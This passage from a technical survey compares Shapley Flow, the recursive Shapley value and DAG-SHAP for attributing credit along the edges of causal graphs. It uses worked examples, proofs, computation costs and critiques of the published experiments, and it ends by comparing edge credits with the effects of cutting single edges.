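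The recursive Shapley value always gives the sources the same credit as Shapley Flow does, because both rules compute the sources' ordinary Shapley values. The two rules can differ only further down the graph.

### Axioms for each node

Singal and Michailidis prove that RSV is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Flow conservation: the credits of the sources add up to the change in output, and at each intermediate node the credit in equals the credit out.
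- Flow symmetry: two edges that leave the same node get equal credit if they add the same amount to $v_j$ whichever of the node's other edges are active.
- Flow nullity: an edge that never changes $v_j$ gets no credit.
- Flow linearity: the credits in the game $v_j + v'_j$ are the sums of the credits in the games $v_j$ and $v'_j$.

They motivate linearity with two populations that have the same graph but different equations. Mixing the populations and then computing the credits should give the same result as computing the credits for each population and then mixing those.

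Flow conservation is an axiom of RSV, whereas Wang and colleagues derive it from efficiency and boundary consistency. RSV also has an explicit symmetry axiom, which Shapley Flow lacks.

The proof applies Shapley's theorem to one node at a time. For the game at node $j$, the four flow axioms are Shapley's four conditions, so his formula is the only solution. This makes the proof short, but the result depends mostly on how $v_j$ is defined. Someone could accept all of Shapley's conditions and still doubt that $v_j$ is the right game to apply them to.

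### One product, two divisions

A small non-linear graph shows how the two rules can differ. Two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, both change from 0 to 1. They feed a node $M = X_1 + X_2$, which feeds two copies, $A = M$ and $B = M$. The output is $Y = A \cdot B^2$, which rises from 0 to $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$. Both rules give each source 4 points, so 8 points flow into $M$ and must be divided between the edges $M \to A$ and $M \to B$.

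In Shapley Flow, $M$ changes twice, once for each source. It sends two messages each time, in either order.

| Change in $M$ | First message goes to | Output after each message | Credit for $M \to A$ | Credit for $M \to B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $A$ | 0, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | $B$ | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | $A$ | 2, then 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 to 2 | $B$ | 4, then 8 | 4 | 3 |

Averaging over the two orders gives each edge ½ for the first change. For the second change, $M \to A$ gets 2.5 and $M \to B$ gets 4.5, so their totals are 3 and 5.

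RSV splits credit at $M$ through a game whose players are the edges $M \to A$ and $M \to B$. If only $M \to A$ is active, $B$ keeps receiving the background value of 0, so the output stays at 0 whatever the sources do, and no credit flows into $M$. The same holds if only $M \to B$ is active. If both are active, 8 points of credit flow into $M$. Since the two edges contribute equally, each gets 4.

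The difference comes from the values an edge can carry while it waits for an update. In Shapley Flow, a waiting edge keeps the last value it delivered. When the second source changes, $A$ can already be 2 while $B$ is still 1, or the other way round. The output is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, because $B$ is squared. This gap of 2 is the gap between the credits of 3 and 5. In RSV, an inactive edge always carries the background value, so $A$ and $B$ are either equal or one of them is 0.

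If a single source changed $M$ from 0 to 2 in one step, Shapley Flow would also give credits of 4 and 4. With four sources that each supply ½, it would give 2.75 and 5.25, and as the sources become smaller and more numerous, the credits approach 2.67 and 5.33. RSV gives 4 and 4 in every case. So the way Shapley Flow divides credit at $M$ depends on how many steps $M$ takes to reach its final value, even if that value and everything after $M$ stay the same.

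That is a drawback when the number of steps reflects only how an analyst happened to draw the graph. On the other hand, the square doesn't affect RSV's split. RSV would give 4 and 4 for any product of powers of $A$ and $B$ that rises from 0 to 8, because changing either factor alone leaves the product at 0.

Changes upstream also affect RSV's credits. In the earlier example with three interchangeable inputs, where one is enough to make the output 1, adding a shared node above the first two lowers each of their credits from ⅓ to ¼ under both rules. The two rules give the same credits on a tree like this one, where every intermediate node has only one parent, because each node changes just once in a depth-first run and no edge is left with an outdated intermediate value.

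### Two unique solutions

Wang and colleagues call Shapley Flow the unique solution to their axioms, and Singal and colleagues make the same claim for RSV. Both theorems can be true because the two sets of axioms differ. Even the two axioms that look most alike, Shapley Flow's dummy axiom and RSV's flow nullity, are different. Both give zero credit to an edge that makes no difference, but the situations in which the edge must make no difference vary between them.

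To see this, we can keep the graph above and replace the output with a function that is 1 for one particular pair of values and 0 for all others. The output is then 0 in both the background and foreground runs.

| Output is 1 only if | Shapley Flow, $M \to A$ and $M \to B$ | RSV, $M \to A$ and $M \to B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 2$ and $B = 1$ | ½ and −½ | 0 and 0 |
| $A = 2$ and $B = 0$ | 0 and 0 | ½ and −½ |

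In the first row, Shapley Flow gives credit to edges that are redundant under flow nullity. In the second, RSV gives credit to edges that are dummies in every depth-first history. Neither pair of values occurs in a normal run, where $A$ and $B$ are always equal, so we could not decide which rule to prefer by observing the model in normal use.

Singal and Michailidis write that anyone who accepts their axioms should use only RSV, but they also suggest exploring other sets of axioms. Their article does not discuss Shapley Flow and refers readers to the 2021 paper for links to explainable machine learning. In their conference slides for that paper, Singal and colleagues describe RSV's "top-down" philosophy as fundamentally different from a "bottom-up" one, but they do not name a rival method.

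The choice therefore depends on what we want an edge to carry when it doesn't have the new value. The background value is the natural choice for comparing two complete runs, because every edge we switch off then carries a value from one of them. The last delivered value suits a process in which the sources actually change one after another.

### Computing the credits

In a linear graph, RSV has a closed form. Let $a_{jk}$ be the coefficient of node $j$ in the equation for node $k$, and let $\Delta x_j$ be the difference between the foreground and background values of $j$. The weight $c_{jk}$ is the change in output for each unit of change sent along the edge from $j$ to $k$. For an edge into the output it is just the coefficient, and for any other edge we work backwards:

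$$c_{jk} = a_{jk} \sum_{k \to l} c_{kl}, \qquad \pi_{jk} = \Delta x_j \, c_{jk}$$

In the sprinkler example, the sprinkler changes by 6 and each unit it adds to the wetness adds one unit to the prediction, so the edge from sprinkler to wetness gets 6, as before.

This takes one pass forwards for the changes and one backwards for the weights, so the time grows only with the number of nodes and edges. The two rules agree on linear graphs, so there it also gives the Shapley Flow credits without following every path. The earlier chain with 20 edges and 1,024 paths needs a few dozen operations.

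Non-linear graphs are much harder. Singal and Michailidis looked for a similar shortcut for equations that contain products of two variables, with a background of 0. They found that if we write the output as a sum of products of coefficients, each node splits a term equally among its outgoing edges that appear in that term. But the number of terms makes this impractical too.

For the general case they prove a formula based on paths. Let $W$ be a path from the starting node to node $i$, with $|W|$ nodes. The sister edges of the path are the other edges that leave its nodes, and $E_W$ is a set of active sister edges. The path plus the edge from $i$ to $j$ has $|W|$ edges, and $V$ runs over all subsets of them:

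$$\pi_{ij} = \sum_{W} \sum_{E_W} \kappa_W(E_W) \sum_{V} (-1)^{|W| - |V|}\, y(E_W \cup V, \text{all edges from other nodes})$$

The weight $\kappa_W(E_W)$ is the product of the Shapley weights at the nodes along the path. The innermost sum isolates the part of the output that is present only when every edge of the path is active. For a path with two edges, this sum is the output with both active, minus the two outputs with only one active, plus the output with neither.

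We can check the formula on the edge $M \to A$ in the product graph. The path through $X_1$ has two sister edges, one from the starting node to $X_2$ and one from $M$ to $B$, and their four combinations have equal weight. If $M \to B$ is inactive, the output is always 0, so the innermost sum is 0 too. If $M \to B$ is active, the sum is 1 without $X_2$ and 7 with it. The average of 0, 0, 1 and 7 is 2. The path through $X_2$ also contributes 2, so the edge gets its 4 points.

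An exact calculation can require a number of terms that grows exponentially with the number of edges. Singal and Michailidis therefore estimate the sum over sister edges by the Monte Carlo method. At each node on the path, they draw how many sister edges to activate, with every number equally likely, and then choose that many at random. They compute the innermost sum for this choice and average the results over $S$ draws. The estimate $\hat\pi_{ij}$ is correct on average, its variance falls in proportion to $1/S$, and for any error $t \ge 0$

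$$P\bigl(|\pi_{ij} - \hat\pi_{ij}| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp(-\beta_{ij} S t^2)$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is a positive constant that depends on the edge. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many draws. Because the algorithm estimates each edge separately, the credits in a cut add up to the change in output only approximately, whereas a single Shapley Flow run matches it exactly.

Singal and Michailidis tested the estimator on graphs with several layers, in which each node is the product of all nodes in the previous layer. The correct credits are known from symmetry. With three layers of three nodes, for example, each edge into the output should get ⅓. The estimate for such an edge had a standard deviation of about 0.06 with 100 draws and 0.02 with 900.

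Computing 900 draws took about 90 seconds with three layers of seven nodes and around seven hours with five layers, because the algorithm still goes through every path and every subset of each path's edges. Singal and Michailidis propose sampling the paths and subsets as well.

### Two stones and one bottle

One of the two applications is a standard puzzle about an effect with two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle, and both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. In the simplest model, the bottle shatters if at least one of them throws. A more detailed model adds a node for whether each rock hits, and Billy's rock can hit only if Suzy's does not.

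Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on the person. It gives Suzy and Billy ½ each in the simple model, but gives ½ to Suzy and 0 to Billy in the detailed one. Pearl's path-specific effects give each of them 1 in both models. RSV gives each of them ½ in both, because a source's credit depends only on how the output responds to the sources.

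The credits inside the detailed model show that such results need careful reading. A short calculation gives the same numbers for RSV and Shapley Flow.

| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| Suzy throws → Suzy's rock hits | ½ |
| Billy throws → Billy's rock hits | ½ |
| Suzy's rock hits → Billy's rock hits | −¼ |
| Suzy's rock hits → bottle shatters | ¾ |
| Billy's rock hits → bottle shatters | ¼ |

Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle in either the background run or the foreground run, yet the edge from his hit to the shattering gets ¼. This credit comes from hypothetical cases in which his throw takes effect without hers. Singal and Michailidis point out that we can instead describe the events as two successive changes, first Suzy's throw and then Billy's. This description gives Suzy all the credit, and it is the better one if we know that she threw first.

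### Fair and unfair routes to an income

The other application separates the routes by which race and sex affect income. In the graph, race, age and sex are the sources, and education, marital status and working hours lie between them and the chance of a high income. Singal and Michailidis treat the direct edges from race and sex to income as unfair. They based the graph on published work that used census data but invented the equations.

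The experiment changed race and sex together and kept age at 40. With strong direct effects, the chance of a high income rose from 0.46 to 0.89. RSV assigned about 90 percent of this 0.43 increase to the two direct edges and the rest to the routes through education, marital status and hours. Path-specific effects added up to 0.54, more than the whole increase.

With the direct effects set to zero, the increase was only 0.05, and RSV assigned 0.04 of it to the route through education and 0.01 to the route through hours. With weak direct effects of race and sex, each of the two direct edges got 0.05 and the total rose to 0.15.

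These results show that RSV can separate effects that the equations already contain. They cannot show which routes are unfair, because an indirect route may also reflect discrimination, such as unequal access to education. Singal and Michailidis illustrate this by adding a node for where a person lives and counting the edge from location to education as unfair. In one version, RSV attributes 0.01 of the total increase of 0.16 to that edge.

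Singal and Michailidis assume that the graph and its equations are known, but in a real dispute someone would first have to estimate them. They consider it critical to find out how model errors and hidden common causes affect the credits before anyone uses RSV in real cases.

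## Credit for what an intermediate node adds itself

Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value both make every intermediate node pass on exactly the credit it receives, so the credit on an edge can mix what a node inherits from other variables with what it adds itself. For example, a patient's blood pressure may be higher than the background patient's partly because of age and partly for reasons that no other variable explains, and the edge from blood pressure to the prediction carries the credit for both parts. Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP (for "directed acyclic graph"), is meant to credit each feature only with the part it adds itself. It also assigns credit to edges, but it uses different orderings, and the sum of its credits over the whole graph equals the change in output.

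### Fixing one edge at a time

In DAG-SHAP, to fix an edge means to make it carry its sender's foreground value. Every node computes its value from what its incoming edges carry and sends the result along any outgoing edge that we have not fixed yet. If a node also depends on noise, we average over the noise. With $U(S)$ for the expected output when the edges in $S$ are fixed, and $P_\pi(e)$ for the edges that come before $e$ in the ordering $\pi$, the credit of an edge is

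$$\Psi(e) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\bigl[U(P_\pi(e) \cup \{e\}) - U(P_\pi(e))\bigr]$$

The set $\Pi$ contains all topological orderings of the edges, in which every edge into a node comes before any edge out of it. Such an ordering can leave one branch of the graph for another and return later, which a depth-first ordering cannot do. It also contains each edge exactly once, while a depth-first ordering may contain the same edge several times.

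Within one ordering, the edges' contributions add up to the output with all edges fixed minus the output with none fixed. The credits of all edges therefore add up to the change being explained. Sun and colleagues measure this change from the model's average output over the data, but the formula also works with a single background input. A feature's score is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges, as in Shapley Flow.

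### Sharing credit out or passing it on

The sprinkler example shows how different the results can be. The season determines every other node in that graph, so none of them adds anything of its own.

| Edge | Shapley Flow | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Season to rain | −3 | −3 |
| Season to sprinkler | 12 | 12 |
| Rain to wetness | −3 | 0 |
| Sprinkler to wetness | 6 | 0 |
| Sprinkler to prediction | 6 | 0 |
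| Wetness to prediction | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 21 | 9 |

When we fix the edge from season to sprinkler, the sprinkler switches to 6 and immediately sends this value on, so the prediction rises by 12. When we later fix the edges that leave the sprinkler, they already carry 6, so the prediction stays the same. DAG-SHAP divides the 9 points among the edges, and once an edge has received credit for a change, no later edge can receive it. Shapley Flow passes the same credit along from edge to edge.

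In any graph, DAG-SHAP gives 0 to each edge that leaves an intermediate node without noise, because it first fixes all edges into that node, and they already determine the node's value. In a graph without noise, all the credit therefore goes to the edges that leave the sources. The feature scores for the sprinkler graph are 9, 0, 0 and 0. They match the asymmetric Shapley values and are open to the same objection, that intermediate nodes get no credit.

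Sun and colleagues intend this result, since their dummy condition requires a score of zero for any feature with no influence of its own on the outcome. But in a trained neural network, the input and the weights determine every value, so all edges beyond the input would get 0. This makes the method unsuitable for tracing a change through the network.

### A node with noise of its own

The two methods are easier to compare when an intermediate node adds something of its own. Let $X_2 = X_1 + u_2$, where $u_2$ is noise, and let the output be $Y = \max(X_1, X_2)$. Both $X_1$ and $u_2$ change from 0 to 1, so $X_2$ and $Y$ rise from 0 to 2.

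DAG-SHAP has no edge for the noise. Its three edges have three topological orderings, because $X_1 \to X_2$ must come before $X_2 \to Y$.

| Ordering | $X_1 \to X_2$ | $X_1 \to Y$ | $X_2 \to Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_1 \to Y$, $X_2 \to Y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to Y$, $X_1 \to Y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1 \to Y$, $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to Y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

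Fixing $X_2 \to Y$ raises the value on that edge from 1 to 2, and this last step is exactly what the noise contributes.

Shapley Flow treats $u_2$ as a second source with an edge to $X_2$. The graph then has four depth-first orderings, and the direct edge $X_1 \to Y$ gets credit in only one of them, when $X_1$ comes before $u_2$ and sends its direct message first. The credits are ¼ for $X_1 \to Y$, ¾ for $X_1 \to X_2$, 1 for $u_2 \to X_2$ and 7/4 for $X_2 \to Y$, which is the sum of the ¾ that $X_2$ inherited and the 1 from its own noise. Both methods give $X_1$ and the noise a total of 1 each, and differ only in how they divide $X_1$'s credit between its two edges.

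The DAG-SHAP split depends on how long the routes are. Suppose we add a feature $Z$ that copies $X_2$, and the model takes $Z$ as input instead of $X_2$. The direct edge now comes first in one of four orderings, so its credit falls from ⅓ to ¼, and with a second copy it would fall to ⅕. In Shapley Flow, the edge's credit stays at ¼ however many copies we add. This is guaranteed by boundary consistency, a condition DAG-SHAP lacks, because the copies only describe the downstream part of the model in more detail.

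### Two charges against Shapley Flow

Sun and colleagues compare eight methods by four properties:

- Causality: a feature's score depends on the effects of interventions, and correlation alone cannot create credit.
- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to the change in output.
- Externality: a feature can gain credit from cooperating with its descendants.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherits from its causes.

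In their comparison only DAG-SHAP has all four. Shapley Flow has causality and externality but lacks the other two.

The efficiency criticism accurately describes the feature scores, which add up to 21 in the sprinkler example. But Wang and colleagues define efficiency for each boundary, not for the scores of all nodes together. Someone who wants a single list of shares can read it from a cut, but must first choose a boundary, which DAG-SHAP doesn't require.

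Sun and colleagues' other criticism, that Shapley Flow assumes only nodes without incoming edges can contribute anything of their own, seems mistaken to me. It is literally true, but noise nodes have no incoming edges, and Wang and colleagues attach one to every variable in their experiments. The credit of 1 on $u_2 \to X_2$ is the part that $X_2$ adds itself. The criticism fits Singal and Michailidis's opening example better, because that example contains no noise, but their general method also allows noise.

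A medical example in the Shapley Flow paper separates the two parts. The foreground person's serum magnesium is 1.63 and the background person's is 1.37. Independent SHAP gives magnesium a credit of −0.21 towards the predicted risk of death, while Shapley Flow gives magnesium's noise node −0.15. Wang and colleagues trace the difference in credit to race, which also differs between the two people. In their data, changing race from Black to White raises average magnesium by 0.07, so race accounts for part of the 0.26 rise in magnesium. They warn that their causal graph greatly simplifies how race relates to such measurements.

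We can meet both objections with the same cut. If we put only the noise nodes and the other sources on the data side, the credits of their outgoing edges add up to the whole change, and each variable's own contribution appears separately. In the max example, these contributions are 1 and 1.

### Whether the noise can be known

A better argument for DAG-SHAP is that it doesn't need the value of the noise. Crediting noise terms is an older idea. Janzing and colleagues write every variable as a function of the noise terms upstream of it, and define a node's intrinsic contribution by applying the Shapley value to those terms. They use this to explain uncertainty in a target variable, such as its variance, rather than a single prediction. If $X_1$ and $u_2$ in the max example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each contributes 1/12 to the variance of $Y$, which is half the total.

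Sun and colleagues object that a causal graph and observed data generally do not determine the noise, so this approach needs stronger assumptions. Their objection also applies to the noise nodes of Shapley Flow. Suppose $X_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $X_1$ is, the model returns $X_2$, and both features change from 0 to 1. Two equations fit the data equally well. The first sets $X_2$ equal to the noise $u_2$. The second sets $X_2$ to $u_2$ when $X_1$ is 0 and to $1 - u_2$ when $X_1$ is 1. Under the first equation, the noise changes from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Under the second, the noise stays at 0 and $X_1$ gets all the credit.

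The threshold rule that Wang and colleagues use for discrete variables amounts to choosing the first equation, and observed data could not confirm that choice. DAG-SHAP needs only the distribution of $X_2$ for each value of $X_1$, which is the same in both cases, so $X_1$ gets 0 under either equation. This is an advantage when analysts have a graph but don't trust any particular equations for it.

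### How much a cause gains from its effects

Asymmetric Shapley values lack externality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, $X_2 = X_1 u_2$ and $Y = X_1 X_2$. $X_1$ starts at 0, $u_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and both end at 1. Asymmetric Shapley values give each feature ½, whereas DAG-SHAP gives ⅔ to $X_1$ and ⅓ to $X_2$, because the direct edge from $X_1$ to the output can come last and raise $Y$ from 0 to 1.

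This gain requires a route to the output that bypasses the effect. Suppose the model reads only $X_2 = X_1 u_2$, and both $X_1$ and $u_2$ change from 0 to 1. There is only one topological ordering, with $X_1 \to X_2$ first. Fixing that edge changes nothing while $u_2$ is 0, so $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets the entire increase of 1. But neither $X_1$ nor $u_2$ could raise the output alone, and Shapley Flow gives each of them ½. The proof of externality in the DAG-SHAP paper covers only a feature with a path to the output that is independent of the descendant. In this example, DAG-SHAP has the same weakness that Sun and colleagues criticize in asymmetric values.

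### Errors in the published max example

The DAG-SHAP paper also uses the max example, but with $X_1$ and $u_2$ uniform between 0 and 1 and an explained input of $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$. Sun and colleagues report DAG-SHAP scores of 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$. They calculate causal Shapley values, which fix whole nodes, as 3/4 and 5/4. They conclude that $X_1$ should rank first, as it does under DAG-SHAP.

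Two of the numbers behind this result do not follow from the stated distributions. The paper puts the expected output at 0 before any edge is fixed, but the average of $X_1 + u_2$ is 1. With only $X_1 \to Y$ fixed, the paper gives an expected output of 5/4. The correct value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(1, X_1 + u_2)] = 1 + \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{7}{6}$$

The value 5/4 would be correct if $X_2$ were uniform between 0 and 2, which a sum of two independent uniform variables is not.

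With the corrected numbers, $X_1 \to X_2$ gets 4/9, $X_1 \to Y$ gets 1/18 and $X_2 \to Y$ gets ½, so both features score ½. The tie makes sense because $X_2$ is never smaller than $X_1$ and the output is always $X_1 + u_2$, where the two terms have the same role.

The paper also mentions a baseline of zero for both features. If we take this to mean that $X_1$ starts at 0 while $u_2$ stays random, the two expected outputs are ½ and 1, and the scores are 1 and ½. $X_1$ then does rank first, but only because the noise already starts at ½ on average and so changes less. The criticism of causal Shapley values still holds after the correction, because with uniform distributions they give ¼ to $X_1$ and ¾ to $X_2$. Fixing $X_2$ as a whole also credits it with what it inherited.

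### The experiments and their benchmark

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on one synthetic and two real datasets, each with a neural network and with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In the synthetic data, $X_1$, $X_2$ and two noise terms are uniform between 0 and 10, and

$$X_3 = X_1 + X_2 + u_3, \qquad X_4 = X_1 + X_2 + u_4, \qquad Y = X_1X_3 + X_2X_4$$

The task with the Census Income data was to use six features, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task with the Griliches data, from the US labour market, was to predict the logarithm of weekly income from IQ, education and years in the current job. The table gives each method's mean absolute error against a benchmark, first for the neural network and then for XGBoost.

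| Method | Synthetic | Census | Griliches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 / 4.21 | 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 / 33.98 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| Independent SHAP | 19.80 / 21.30 | 0.29 / 0.59 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 31.02 / 32.15 | 0.61 / 1.59 | 2.44 / 0.67 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 / 94.09 | 0.63 / 2.11 | 1.76 / 0.95 |

For scale, the synthetic output averages about 167. DAG-SHAP has the smallest error in every column, but the benchmark all but guarantees this.

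To build the benchmark for the synthetic data, Sun and colleagues replaced $X_1$ with three copies, one for each of its outgoing edges, and did the same with $X_2$. They then computed asymmetric causal Shapley values on the new graph and added up the copies' scores. Because every node in the new graph has exactly one outgoing edge, setting a copy to its foreground value is the same as fixing one edge of the original graph, and putting causes before effects is the same as putting the edges in topological order. The benchmark therefore applies DAG-SHAP's own definition to a redrawn graph.

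An exact calculation of DAG-SHAP would thus have an error of 0 on the synthetic data, and its reported errors measure only how well the program estimates its own target. Sun and colleagues ran every estimate twice and subtracted the difference between the two runs to remove the effect of sampling. On the synthetic data, this reduced DAG-SHAP's error from 4.21 to 0.30 with XGBoost and from 6.84 to 3.12 with the neural network. They correctly attribute DAG-SHAP's lead to the way it assigns credit, but the benchmark assigns credit in the same way. The errors in the other rows measure how far each method is from DAG-SHAP rather than from a correct answer.

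They left out Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value because every feature in these datasets has a contribution of its own. Adding noise nodes would have made the comparison possible, and Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP would have disagreed. If $X_1$, $X_2$, $u_3$ and $u_4$ all change from 0 to 1 in the synthetic equations, the output rises by 6. Shapley Flow gives 2.5 each to $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.5 to each noise term. DAG-SHAP gives 2.25 each to $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.75 each to $X_3$ and $X_4$.

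The gap comes from products such as $X_1 u_3$, where neither factor has any effect without the other. Shapley Flow splits the credit for the product equally. In DAG-SHAP, the edge from $X_3$ to the output can only be added after two other edges, so it usually comes after the direct edge from $X_1$ and completes the product. This ordering alone gives it ¾ of the credit. The equal split would have counted as an error on the benchmark.

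### Sampling topological orderings

As with Shapley Flow, exact calculation is feasible only for small graphs. Sun and colleagues sampled 200 orderings for each prediction in the main experiments. For a graph with $m$ edges, $\tau$ sampled orderings and contributions that vary by at most $r$, they prove that the estimated score $\bar\Phi(i)$ of feature $i$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(|\bar\Phi(i) - \Phi(i)| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2m\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2\tau\epsilon^2}{m^2r^2}\Bigr)$$

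This guarantee is conservative. With eight edges and $r = 1$, it requires about 18,500 orderings to ensure an error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

Each ordering requires one update per edge, so DAG-SHAP doesn't have to follow every path through the graph. A larger test used the synthetic graph repeated 25 times, for a total of 100 features and 200 edges. Computing 128 orderings for one prediction took 57.5 seconds with 128 parallel threads. Two independent estimates differed by an average of 5.17 percent with 128 orderings and 3.71 percent with 384.

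The published algorithm could hardly have produced these results as written, because it draws random orders of all the edges and discards any that aren't topological. In the small synthetic graph, one order in nine is topological. With 25 separate copies of it, the chance falls to one in $3^{50}$, or about one in $7 \times 10^{23}$, so the program presumably generated valid orders directly. *Más allá de Shapley* (2026) develops a procedure for sampling topological orders of features uniformly at random, to approximate asymmetric Shapley values. The same approach would work for edges, because the rules about which edge must precede which also form a graph without cycles.

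## What an edge's credit says about cutting the edge

Wang and colleagues suggest using edge credits to tell a user what would happen if a single causal link broke. For example, if a new drug stopped blood pressure from rising with age, a hospital might want to know how its survival predictions would change.

We can test the suggestion by comparing an edge's credit with the effect of cutting the edge. To cut an edge, we switch it off in the foreground run, as we did in the sprinkler graph. The effect of the cut is how much the output falls.

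### Linear models

In any linear graph, the credit of an edge equals the effect of cutting it, as in the sprinkler example. But we can add credits to predict the effect of several cuts only if no path contains more than one of the cut edges. In that example, the edge from season to sprinkler has a credit of 12 and the edge from sprinkler to wetness has a credit of 6, but cutting both lowers the prediction by 12, not 18, because the first cut already keeps the sprinkler off and leaves the second edge with no change to pass on.

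The tests in which Shapley Flow made no errors all used linear models. Besides the random ten-node graphs and the medical data on 9,932 people, Wang and colleagues used census data on 32,561 people, with 12 features and income as the outcome. Shapley Flow again had no error for direct or total effects (they call total effects indirect). On-manifold SHAP had a mean error of 0.4 for both. Independent SHAP was exact for direct effects and had an error of 0.1 for total effects, while asymmetric Shapley values had errors of 0.4 for direct effects and 0.1 for total effects.

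In the medical data, the mean error for total effects was 0.8 for independent SHAP (standard deviation 2.7) and 0.6 for asymmetric values (standard deviation 1.9), so a few large errors must account for much of these averages. Asymmetric values had no error when Wang and colleagues counted only the source nodes. Under that method, an intermediate node gets credit only for its own noise, so its credit is less than its total effect if it also passes on a change from its causes.

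Any rule that recovers the coefficients along each path does well on linear tests. Sewall Wright's path coefficients, Pearl's natural effects, the recursive Shapley value and cutting each edge once would all have had zero error too, so the tests give no reason to prefer Shapley Flow to these alternatives.

### The survival model

Wang and colleagues trained a non-linear survival model of 100 decision trees. The earlier example of a 40-year-old used this model. The person's age got a credit of 0.1 under independent SHAP, −0.26 under on-manifold SHAP and 0.16 under asymmetric Shapley values.

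The edge credits help explain why the two positive numbers differ. Age has a direct edge to the prediction and other edges to variables such as blood pressure. Independent SHAP includes only the direct effect, while the asymmetric value also includes what age contributes through other variables. That indirect contribution accounts for most of the 0.06 difference. The negative number comes from correlation and matches no path in the graph.

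Serum protein, which was 6.5 in this person and 7.6 in the background, had a credit of −0.09 under independent SHAP and 0 under asymmetric values. Asymmetric values give the credit to a node for blood protein, which is upstream of serum protein in the graph. Wang and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the asymmetric values could miss that changing serum protein may have a larger effect on the prediction.

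These credits describe the graph that Wang and colleagues drew, which they call an oversimplification based on their limited medical understanding. They fitted each variable's function to observed data, so the edge between age and blood pressure could get credit even if the two were related only through a common cause missing from the graph. In that case, there would be no causal effect along the edge for a drug to block.

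Wang and colleagues did not compare the credits in this example with the effects of cutting edges, and they did not run a user study to test whether people could predict those effects from the diagrams. The diagrams show only the ten edges with the largest credits. This keeps them readable, but they can leave out an edge that matters when we cut it, because such an edge can have zero credit.

### The same credit, different effects

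The simplest counterexamples have two sources, each with one edge to the output. Both sources change from 0 to 1.

| Output | Change in output | Credit of each edge | Fall after cutting one edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR) | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 1 if both inputs are 1 (AND) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each edge has a credit of ½ in both OR and AND, but cutting one edge has no effect on OR's output and removes all of AND's. A credit of ½ is therefore not enough to predict the effect of cutting an edge.

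In the XOR example, the output is 0 in both runs. Whichever edge delivers its message first raises the output to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each edge contributes 1 in one ordering and −1 in the other, so its credit is 0. But cutting either edge changes the output from 0 to 1. A diagram that showed only the edges with the largest credits would leave out both.

With two edges, the credit is the average of the effect of adding the edge to the background run and the effect of cutting it from the foreground run, just as the Shapley value averaged denoising and noising. The credit equals the effect of the cut only when these two effects are equal. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) similarly point out that changing a single input back is only one of the many contributions that an ordinary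 Shapley value averages. With $n$ inputs, that contribution has a weight of $1/n$.

In deeper graphs, the average may not include the effect of the cut. In the earlier example with $Y = A \cdot B^2$, where $A$ and $B$ both copy $M$, cutting the edge from $M$ to $A$ keeps $A$ at 0, so the output falls from 8 to 0. Shapley Flow gives that edge a credit of 3, and the edge gets at most 5 in any single ordering, because $M$ changes in two steps. The recursive Shapley value includes the fall of 8 in its average but gives the edge only 4.

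Weighting the orderings differently would not make every edge's credit equal the effect of cutting that edge. Efficiency requires the credits in a cut set to add up to the change in output. In the AND example, that change is 1, but cutting either edge alone lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2. Therefore, no rule that satisfies efficiency can match the effects of single cuts in every model.

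It is easier to find out what happens when one edge breaks by cutting it and running the graph again. For one pair of inputs, a graph with 20 edges needs 20 of these runs plus the foreground run, far fewer than the 10,000 orderings that Wang and colleagues sampled. But single cuts can miss backup routes. Suppose one source sends its value along three edges, and the output is the majority of the three values. When the source changes from 0 to 1, each edge gets a credit of ⅓. The output stays at 1 if we cut any one edge, but falls to 0 if we cut any two. We can correctly infer from the non-zero credits that each edge can contribute, but not how many edges have to fail before the output changes.

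### Measuring the strength of an edge

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) treats an edge as a communication channel and measures its strength by cutting it. After the cut, the receiving node gets a random value drawn from the sender's usual distribution instead of the sender's current value. The edge's strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut, a measure of how far apart they are.

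They also use XOR as a test. If both inputs are independent fair coin flips, setting one input to 0 or 1 leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that input's average causal effect is zero. But cutting its edge replaces the input with an independent random value, so the output no longer depends on the other input either. The relative entropy is 1 bit for each edge, so the measure detects an influence that the average effect misses.

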